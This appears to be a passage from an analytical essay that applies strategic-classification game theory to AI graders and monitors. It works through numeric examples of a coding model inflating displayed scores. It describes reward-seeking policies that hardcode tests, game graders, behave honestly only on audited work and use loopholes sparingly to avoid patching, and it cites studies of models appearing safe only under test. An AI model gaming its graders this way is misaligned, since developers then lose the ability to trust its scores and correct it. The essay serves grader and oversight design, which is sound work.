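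However, a policy can change its behaviour quickly for reasons other than reward. Training might have reinforced a habit of writing more general code whenever a prompt mentions hidden tests. This habit would look like a response to the grader made without any change in weights, but it shouldn't extend to a kind of grader that was absent from training. A policy might also change its code because it takes the tests as a hint about what its user wants, which is why the experiments on o3 set the tests against what the user wants.

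A reward-seeker responds to the grader it believes it faces. It may keep hardcoding if it doesn't believe the announcement, and it will adapt to tests that don't exist if it believes a false one. So a developer who publishes a rule may not get the response that the standard game predicts. Højmark and colleagues trained their models on documents instead of putting the claims in a prompt, partly because they expected a model to doubt something as odd as OpenAI's leadership requiring for-loops.

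Further training might make a reward-seeker care less about reward, or it might only teach the policy that this grader now punishes hardcoding. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because the lesson might not carry over to settings where the policy expects a different grader. They cite preliminary evidence from an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues, where alignment training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

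The same ambiguity affects policies with good intentions. Mallen and Shlegeris's essay describes an aligned AI that loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to hardcode such answers, or might convince it that its developers want them hardcoded. Either change would produce the same response in training. But if the developers later persuaded the AI that they didn't want hardcoded answers, it would have a reason to stop only if it had been acting on the mistaken belief.

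### Which system is the agent

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone changed a thermostat's heater into a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, most policies from reinforcement learning would pursue something else only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy.

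Language models complicate this. Kenton and colleagues point out that people reliably pass the test, and that it's easy to tell a person about a change. A frozen language model can also find out about a change from its prompt. If it then acts differently because its actions now have different effects, it seems to pass too. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. A frozen model would be an agent with respect to its grader if it sought reward, but not if it were a collection of habits.

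Their method can also test what an agent values for its own sake. It cuts a variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in it. The mouse on the ice, for example, cares how slippery the ice is only because this affects whether it reaches the cheese. Applied to training, the method implies that the training process follows the reward value used in the update. If the unit tests kept running but their results no longer entered the update, training would stop responding to them. A reward-seeking policy with frozen weights might still try to pass those tests if it believed that they counted.

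What counts as the agent can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The actor responds only to the critic's ratings, and the critic is only trying to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible diagram of this system in which the critic is the only agent. That diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward at all. If the analyst instead treats the actor and critic as a single agent, that agent does have an incentive to influence the reward.

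A policy might not have a high score as its objective, even if the larger system of policy, grader and update rule reliably moves towards higher scores. There may then be no single answer to which of the two is the follower. It is more useful for a grader's designer to ask which system could respond to a particular change, and how quickly.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' method on related grounds. The method can give opposite results for two models of essentially the same mouse, depending on whether the model includes extra variables for how the mouse's parts work. The paper also argues for a continuous measure of goal-directedness rather than a yes-or-no answer. A continuous measure suits trained policies better, since a policy might respond strongly to its grader on coding tasks and hardly at all elsewhere.

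### How speed decides who leads

In the standard game, the follower responds instantly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) instead lets both sides learn over time, and finds that the order of play depends on which side adapts faster.

Spam is their running example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers should choose emails that will do well after the filter has adapted to them, rather than emails that beat today's filter. This makes the spammers the leaders. Drivers for a ride-sharing company did something similar when they logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then came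 back.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, as long as the difference in speed is large and the agents learn well from experience. Both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In one of their examples, a rule predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight, and the correct weight for honest data is 1. Each person can inflate their feature by up to 2. If everyone adds m to it, the most accurate weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), so the inflation raises each person's prediction by m/(1 + m²).

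When the rule is fixed in advance, every agent adds the full 2. The decision-maker foresees this and sets the weight to 0.2, so each agent gains 0.4. When the decision-maker keeps retraining, the agents do best by adding only 1, which keeps the weight at 0.5, so each gains 0.5. The decision-maker's avoidable error also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

Zrnic and colleagues write about people and online platforms, so applying their result to trained policies is an inference. In an ordinary training run, the grader stays the same for thousands of updates. The developer therefore acts more slowly than the training process, which makes the developer the leader and the training process the follower, whatever the policy's objective is. The developer should judge a grader by the behaviour it will produce once training has had time to respond.

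The policy doesn't become the leader just because the developer starts patching the grader faster than the policy changes. To lead, the slower side has to take the other side's reaction into account. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses the score the grader gave at the time and has no term for the patch that might follow, so training only adapts the policy to the latest version of the grader. Garrido-Merchán gives a related warning that treating the other players as a fixed environment works when they are frozen but fails when everyone is learning.

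A policy with long-term aims could lead in the same sense as the ride-sharing drivers, even though the update doesn't. For example, a beyond-episode reward-seeker might use a loophole sparingly so that nobody closes it. It would be leading as long as training didn't push it to use the loophole more often.

After deployment, the weights are usually frozen, but the developer can change a monitor at any time. A policy of habits can't respond to the change, so there is no strategic follower, and the developer can collect the policy's outputs and fit the monitor to them, as in ordinary classification. A reward-seeker can respond within a single conversation, as soon as it has information about the new monitor. It is then the faster side, so the developer leads, as in the standard game. But if the policy has no lasting memory, the response disappears when the conversation ends. Without any information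 about the monitor, the policy has to act on the grader it expects. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a reward-seeker in deployment may well act on the possibility that it is still in training.

Many developers also retrain their models from time to time, which combines the two situations:

| Situation | Policy of learned heuristics | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Training under a fixed grader | The training process follows | The training process follows, and so does the policy |
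| Deployment with frozen weights | Nobody follows | The policy follows the grader it believes in |
| Periodic retraining | The training process follows, but only at the next retraining | The policy can follow at once, and the training process follows later |

If a developer updates the monitor every day and retrains the model every few months, the monitor is the faster side, like the spam filter retrained every couple of hours. If the new rewards come from the updated monitor, retraining could favour behaviour that does well after the monitor has reacted. But Zrnic and colleagues' result describes what happens over many rounds of learning. A model may go through only a handful of retrainings before its developer replaces it, so there is little reason to expect the process to settle into either equilibrium.

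### A follower whose objective the score creates

Unlike the parents who buy books, the training process has no objective until a grader supplies a score. The reference policy corresponds to the parents' original bookshelf, because it shows what the model would write without this round of scoring. But an admissions office wants to judge the original bookshelf, while a developer usually wants the model to improve on the reference. A large change from the reference during training can therefore be what the developer wanted.

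The policy's starting point still affects how accurately the reward model grades its answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. Further away, a high score is more likely to come from an error in the reward model.

The developer, as leader, also controls part of the follower's cost by choosing β, whereas a school can't set the price of books. This part is a penalty that depends on how rarely the reference policy gives an answer, not on how much effort the answer takes. Moving entirely to an answer that the reference policy gives with probability q incurs a penalty of β ln(1/q). The penalty is 4.6β for a trick that starts at 1% and 9.2β for an excellent proof that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, so it discourages the proof more than the trick.

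The most important difference is that scoring can change the follower's objective. Hardt and colleagues and Zrnic and colleagues take that objective as given. In the follower's payoff v f(x′) − c(x, x′), the value v that a parent places on admission exists before the game starts. For a language model, v might start near zero, or at whatever level pretraining left, and then grow because thinking about the grader leads to higher scores. An early grader can therefore help shape the objective of the follower that a later grader scores.

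Measurements of gpt-oss-120b by Højmark and colleagues suggest how large this effect could be. Training on gameable tests more than doubled the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style, although the documents about style were unrelated to those tests. A developer who replaces an exploitable grader late in training may therefore find that the policy adapts to the replacement much more readily than the original model would have.

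## What goes wrong if the designer assumes the wrong follower?

Suppose a grader reviews programs written by a coding model. Their quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, and a program deserves acceptance if its quality is at least 5. The grader sees only a displayed score, which equals the program's quality unless the policy inflates it. The policy can add up to 2 points, for example with confident comments and reassuring test reports that don't improve the program. The designer chooses a threshold, and the grader accepts every program whose displayed score reaches it.

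### Three followers at three thresholds

A best responder inflates a score just enough to reach the threshold if that takes at most 2 points, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. An honest policy never inflates scores. A third policy was trained under a threshold of 5 and still displays exactly 5 whenever the quality is between 3 and 5. The table gives the share of all programs that the grader misjudges.

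| Follower | Threshold 5 | Threshold 5.01 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | 20% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Policy that never inflates | 0% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Policy with the habit, until retraining | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |

At a threshold of 5, the best responder and the policy with the habit display identical scores. Neither displays a score between 3 and 5, and both display exactly 5 for many undeserving programs. A designer who notices this cluster will be tempted to raise the threshold to 5.01, which would have caught all of those programs. The change works on the policy with the habit, which still displays 5, but the best responder adds another hundredth of a point to meet the new threshold.

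A threshold of 7 works like the school's request for 149 books when it wants families with 100. A best responder can raise a program of quality 5 up to 7 but can't raise a worse one that far, so the grader makes no mistakes. With either of the other policies, the grader rejects every program of quality between 5 and 7, which is 40% of the programs that deserve acceptance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-defense, which means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen. In under-defense, followers game more than the designer expected. The paper traces both to human psychology, such as a dislike of losses. Those causes may not apply to a policy, but the errors are the same whatever the cause.

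Retraining changes the bottom row of the table. Under a threshold of 5.01, the policy with the habit already inflates the right programs and needs only a tiny adjustment, so training could quickly restore the 19.9% error rate and erase the benefit of that threshold. Under a threshold of 7, the policy would have to start inflating programs of quality 5 to 7, which it has never done. Training can't reinforce this until the policy happens to try it, so the damage could last for much of the training run.

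### When only some followers inflate

Now suppose that a share p of the programs come from best responders and the rest come from policies that never inflate. For a threshold t between 5 and 7, the grader wrongly accepts best responders' programs with a quality between t − 2 and 5, and wrongly rejects honest policies' programs with a quality between 5 and t. The total error is

[ p(7 − t) + (1 − p)(t − 5) ] / 10

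Raising the threshold by one point changes the error by (1 − 2p)/10. The best threshold is 5 if p is less than 1/2, because every increase raises the error, and 7 if p is more than 1/2, because every increase lowers it. If p is exactly 1/2, every threshold from 5 to 7 gives an error of 10%.

At p = 0.8, a threshold of 7 gives an error of 4% and a threshold of 5 gives 16%. At p = 0.2, these error rates swap. A designer who is unsure whether p is 0.45 or 0.55 therefore can't tell which end of the range to choose, though near 1/2 the choice makes little difference to the total error. It does affect which kind of error occurs, since a low threshold accepts bad programs and a high one rejects good programs by honest policies.

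The mixture could also occur within a single model. There is evidence that some models follow their graders on coding tasks, but they may not do so elsewhere. If they don't, p is the share of the work on which the model acts as a best responder, and a designer who measured p on benchmarks could badly misjudge its value in ordinary use.

### A reward-seeker that is wrong about the threshold

A reward-seeker responds to what it believes the threshold is. If the designer moves the threshold from 5 to 7 and the policy still believes it is 5, the policy will inflate programs of quality 3 to 5 and leave better ones alone. The grader will then reject everything below 7, for an error of 20%. A policy with the habit makes the same errors, but the remedy is different. Convincing the reward-seeker that the threshold is now 7 brings its error to zero without retraining, but it does not change how the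 policy with the habit behaves.

A nearly correct belief about the threshold can be just as bad. A reward-seeker that thinks the threshold is 6.9 when it is 7 displays exactly 6.9 for programs between 4.9 and 6.9, and the grader rejects them all, so the error is still 20%. If it thinks the threshold is 7.1, it gives up only on programs below 5.1, and the error is 1%. If the threshold is 5 but the policy believes it is 7, the grader makes no mistakes, because the policy inflates only programs that would have passed anyway.

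Højmark and colleagues note that models can be wrong about whether a grader is present and what it rewards, and that current models' written reasoning suggests they do make such mistakes. They add that any model can misjudge its target, and that continued training usually reduces these errors. Once a model's weights are frozen, training no longer corrects its errors.

People make similar mistakes, even with full information. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to advise a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. Everyone saw a truthful chart of how much each part of the application counted. 21 of 27 people found the best way to spend the time when the application had two parts of similar importance, but only 1 of 24 did when it had four parts of unequal importance.

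Ebrahimi and colleagues also prove that a designer can do worse with followers who misperceive the rule than with perfectly rational ones, because a strict rule relies on deserving followers to game well enough to pass. This is the problem with the reward-seeker that aims for 6.9.

### Why perfectly rational followers make brittle predictions

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that perfect best response is a poor assumption even for people. If everyone best-responded, scores would pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it, but real data often show neither. In 2003, for example, many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best loans, but the distribution of scores that year appears continuous. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that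 they had a high income. Even participants who knew the app's formula varied a lot in how they responded, though they tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded.

Scores did pile up just above the passing mark on New York's high school exit exams, because the teachers who graded them nudged students over the line. The pile disappeared after reforms largely stopped this. The teachers knew the rule and had almost perfect control of the score, unlike the students. A coding model that can run the visible tests before it submits has some of the teachers' control. If it pursues the score at all, assuming that it best-responds to the rule may be more accurate than assuming the same of most people.

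Jagadeesan and colleagues' second objection is that the theory's predictions about retraining the grader fail if even a few followers aren't strategic. Suppose the designer keeps moving the threshold to wherever it would have made the fewest errors on the latest scores. If everyone is a best responder, the threshold climbs from 5 in small steps, following the pile, until it reaches 6. There, half the programs in the pile deserve acceptance, so the designer has no reason to raise it further.

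If 20% of the programs come from honest policies, the threshold never settles. As it rises, the grader rejects more honest programs. Once it passes about 5.89, a threshold of 5 would have made fewer errors on the latest scores, so the designer returns to 5 and the threshold starts rising again. The actual error cycles between 16% and about 10.7%. A designer who kept the threshold at 7 would get an error of 4%, but would never discover this by fitting the threshold to the latest data. Even with only 1% honest programs, the threshold climbs almost to 6 and then falls back.

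As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose *noisy response*, in which each follower best-responds to the threshold plus a random error. Their errors follow a bell curve, but for a simpler version, suppose that half the followers think the threshold is 0.5 too low and the other half think it is 0.5 too high. At a threshold of 7, the first half aim for 6.5 and miss. The second half aim for 7.5 and pass, but give up on programs between 5 and 5.5. The error rate is 20% for the first half and 5% for the second, or 12.5% overall.

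A designer who assumed perfect best response would choose a threshold of 7, expecting no errors, and get an error rate of 12.5%. Any more lenient threshold from 5 to 6.5 would give 7.5%. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that noise also removes the abrupt pile and gap, and that a stable threshold then exists even when some followers never game.

Noisy response still assumes that followers try to pass. It could describe a reward-seeker with imprecise beliefs, or many copies of a model that read the same instructions slightly differently. It doesn't describe a habit, which keeps the target learned in training even when the designer moves the threshold. A designer can test for this difference by announcing a new threshold without retraining the policy. If the pile moves, the policy is acting on information about the grader. If it stays at 5, the policy may have a habit or may not believe the announcement.

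### The cost of a stricter threshold

In the example, Milli and colleagues' social burden is the average number of points of inflation that deserving programs need to be accepted. At a threshold of 6, 20% of deserving programs fall short, by half a point on average, so the burden is 0.1. At a threshold of 7, 40% fall short, by 1 point on average, so the burden is 0.4. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 therefore adds 0.1 to the burden, and raising it from 6 to 7 adds 0.3.

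When every follower is a best responder, 7 is the most accurate threshold but also the most burdensome one worth considering. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers consider the thresholds in between, particularly Nash equilibria, where neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. In the example, these are the thresholds from 6 to 7. A designer who chooses 6 accepts a 10% error but imposes a quarter of the burden that 7 does.

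Jagadeesan and colleagues add that a designer who assumes perfect best response, even just for convenience, ends up with the strictest rule and the greatest burden within a broad class of models of behaviour. The class includes any follower that never puts more into a change than acceptance is worth and never does worse when the threshold falls.

Adding comments may be no burden to a language model, but somebody has to read them and pay for the computation. Inflated reports also make it harder for users to tell a good program from a mediocre one. An honest policy doesn't inflate its reports, but when the grader rejects its good programs, the developer loses usable work.

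Milli and colleagues also show that stricter thresholds widen the gap between groups if one group finds it harder to change its features. An honest policy is an extreme case because it won't inflate its features at all. At a threshold of 7, a best responder gets 50% of its programs accepted and an equally capable honest policy gets 30%. A developer who chose between the two models by acceptance rate would discard the honest one.

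If followers need time to learn a rule, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually. They mention romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups about gaming Amazon's recommendations. Gradual increases would also suit a training process, which adapts over many updates. The designer can tell whether the policy is responding by checking the true quality of some rejected programs along the way. At a threshold of 5.5, for example, an honest policy has 5% of its programs unfairly rejected, while a best responder has none.

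### Rules that reward real work

So far, nothing the policy does can improve a program, but in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, students can really improve by studying. An hour of study adds 2 points to both scores. Whether a rule can induce study depends on how long a student would have to cheat and copy to gain the same points. If an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other, matching an hour of study takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 hours, so suitable weights on the scores can make study worthwhile. If they add 5 points each, it takes only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, and no weights can make study worthwhile.

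This result assumes that the student compares the options and picks the best one. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave students with behavioural biases to future work. A policy made of habits follows whichever route training has reinforced, without comparing options, so the theorem can fail in both directions.

Suppose the test and homework count equally, so that an hour of study earns 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 1.5. A policy that studies in 1% of its attempts and otherwise cheats or copies earns 1.505 on average. Studying earns 0.495 more than this average, so training slowly makes it more common. But a policy that never tries studying never gets the reward for it, so a rule that would have persuaded a rational student has no effect on that policy.

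With the 5-point version of cheating and copying, the opposite can happen. Those routes now earn 2.5 points, so a rational student would never study. But a policy that always studies and has never tried to cheat will keep studying, because training has no cheating to reinforce. It behaves well under a rule that Kleinberg and Raghavan prove can't work, though it may stop studying after trying something else a few times.

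If the policy tries every route from time to time, training keeps pushing it towards the one that earns the most reward. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition then helps predict where a long training run is likely to end up, but is much less useful for predicting what the policy does before that. The designer therefore has to make real work earn more reward than gaming, and also ensure that the policy does some real work early on. Training it first to imitate good solutions would help with the second.

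The theorem applies more directly to a reward-seeker, which can work out that studying now earns more reward and switch without retraining. But the reward-seeker may misjudge the rule or how well each route works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to accept-or-reject rules and to agents that don't fully understand the rule or which actions affect which features. A student's effort is also limited by the hours available, while a policy's may be limited only by the length of its answers. If that limit is generous, the policy might do the real work and game the score as well.

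When a follower's changes are real improvements, a strict threshold may still be a reasonable choice. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies linear rules when a follower's response can change its true outcome. It shows that the best rule for pure gaming approximates the ideal rule better than one that ignores strategic behaviour. But accuracy isn't the only consideration. If our best responder had to improve its programs by up to 2 points instead of inflating their scores, the grader would make no errors with a threshold of either 5 or 7, but 70% of the programs would end up deserving acceptance at 5, compared with 50% at 7.

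### Publishing, hiding and changing the rule

Hiding the threshold to stop followers from gaming it can reduce or increase the designer's error, depending on the threshold. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the price of opacity as the error under a hidden rule minus the error under a published one, and gives a condition under which the price is positive and the designer should publish. In the example, if a reward-seeker believes that the threshold is 5, a threshold of 7 gives an error of 20% when hidden and zero when published, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. A threshold of 5.01 gives 0.1% when hidden and 19.9% when published, so the price is −19.8 points. Secrecy helps the lenient rule because that rule relies on followers misjudging the threshold, and it hurts the strict rule because that one relies on followers gaming it accurately.

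In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study followers that respond to a weighted average of past rules, like students who look up last year's cutoff. Each past rule gets γ times the weight of the rule after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of starting points from which followers could reach the same display.

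This is probably the closest model in this literature to a reward-seeker whose beliefs come from earlier graders. But the followers still pursue a goal deliberately, unlike a policy that only has habits.

The grader's rule is hard to keep secret during training. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can learn a secret rule by observing its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. Training applies the grader to thousands of the policy's outputs and adjusts the weights after each batch. This can fit the policy to the rule even if nobody describes the rule to it.

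Whether to change the rule also depends on the follower. A designer who expects a reward-seeker should announce any change clearly and believably, at least when the new rule is strict. Announcements are useless if the policy acts from habit, so a designer who expects that should choose a new rule that suits the outputs the policy already produces. In the example, that means using 5.01 until the next retraining and then choosing again, rather than moving to 7 without retraining.

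### Retraining against gaming, and trusting the score

Suppose the designer audits some programs and penalizes inflation. If undetected inflation earns 1 and detected inflation loses 4, a best responder will stop inflating when its estimated chance of being caught exceeds 20%. A reward-seeker may do the same as soon as it learns about the audits. A policy that inflates out of habit needs retraining to weaken the habit, but the improvement may last after the audits end.

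Retraining a reward-seeker may only teach it which programs the designer audits. Højmark and colleagues explain that more training data may not fix this, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader earns as much reward as a policy that wants what the developers want, so training does not penalize it. After retraining, both policies might display honest scores on every audited program. On programs they believed nobody would audit, the honest policy's error at a threshold of 5 would still be zero, while the reward-seeker's could return to 20%. The designer should therefore secretly check some programs that the policy has good reason to think are unaudited.

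Habits aren't always easy to remove either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which language models were trained in four environments with loopholes. The models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, to overstate the correctness of their answers, to copy text that automatic metrics favoured, and to manipulate an exposed score field. In several cases, these tricks were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them by imitating another model. The tricks also spread to other tasks to a limited extent.

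Those experiments are also a reason not to rely on a steady score, because ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved while the hidden shortcut became more common. In our example, the best responder and the policy with the habit both get 70% of their programs accepted at a threshold of 5. This could continue for months without the designer learning how either would respond to a change.

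A steady acceptance rate after a change may even be a warning. Suppose an honest policy gets 50% of its programs accepted at a threshold of 5 and would get 30% accepted at a threshold of 7. If the rate stays at 50% after the designer raises the threshold to 7, either the programs have improved or the policy has started inflating their scores, and the designer can find out which only by checking the programs' actual quality.

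A designer who thinks the policy has only habits can reasonably expect good scores to carry over to similar tasks, and should worry most about unfamiliar ones. But a reward-seeker may behave differently even on a familiar task if it predicts that the task won't be scored. A good score on a safety evaluation is therefore weaker evidence about a reward-seeker than about a policy with stable habits.

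### Assuming the worst follower

A designer who can't tell which follower they have might assume a best responder to be safe. This makes most sense when accepting a bad program is much worse than rejecting a good one. If a wrong acceptance does c times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the threshold of 7 becomes the better choice when p exceeds 1/(1 + c), instead of 1/2. Best responders then need to make up more than 10% of the programs if c = 9, or more than 1% if c = 99. For a monitor that looks for sabotage, a small chance of a capable reward-seeker could justify a very strict rule.

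A designer who gets only one attempt also has reason to be cautious. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study a designer who must commit to a single rule without knowing how much it costs followers to game it. They prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in estimating them can make a rule practically useless in the worst case. They therefore look for the rule with the smallest worst-case error over all the costs the designer considers possible.

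For the three followers in the example, that idea leads to a threshold of 6 rather than 7. At 6, the error is 10% with each follower. The worst error is 20% both at 5, where it comes from the best responder or the habit, and at 7, where it comes from the habit or the honest policy. Here, preparing for the whole range of followers leads to a more lenient threshold than preparing for the cleverest one.

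No threshold in this range protects against a policy that inflates only its bad work, as a model might if it cheats only when an honest attempt has failed. Suppose the policy can aim at any threshold but never inflates a program of quality 5 or more. Each one-point increase in the threshold from 5 to 7 then excludes another 20% of its programs, half of them bad and half good, so the error stays at 20%. The designer would need a better measure of quality, such as hidden tests or human review.

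The strict rule has a large downside if the best responder turns out to be rare. With c = 9 and p slightly above 0.1, the designer is right to choose 7, but the grader then wrongly rejects about 18% of all programs. Someone has to review them, or the developer has to do without them. If reviewers get impatient and start approving rejected programs without proper review, the strict threshold may not offer much protection.

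Using the strict threshold as a training reward is riskier still. At 7, an honest policy earns nothing for a program of quality 6, but earns full reward if it happens to inflate the score by a point. Training will reinforce that inflation, and perhaps any reasoning about the grader that led to it. A threshold of 5 also rewards inflation on 20% of programs, but those programs are bad, so a designer who catches the inflation can penalize it without rejecting good work. At 7, some good programs pass only if the policy inflates their scores, so an initially honest policy may learn to be the follower that the designer feared. A developer who wants the protection of a strict threshold could instead wait until after training and apply it in a monitor whose verdicts are never used as rewards.
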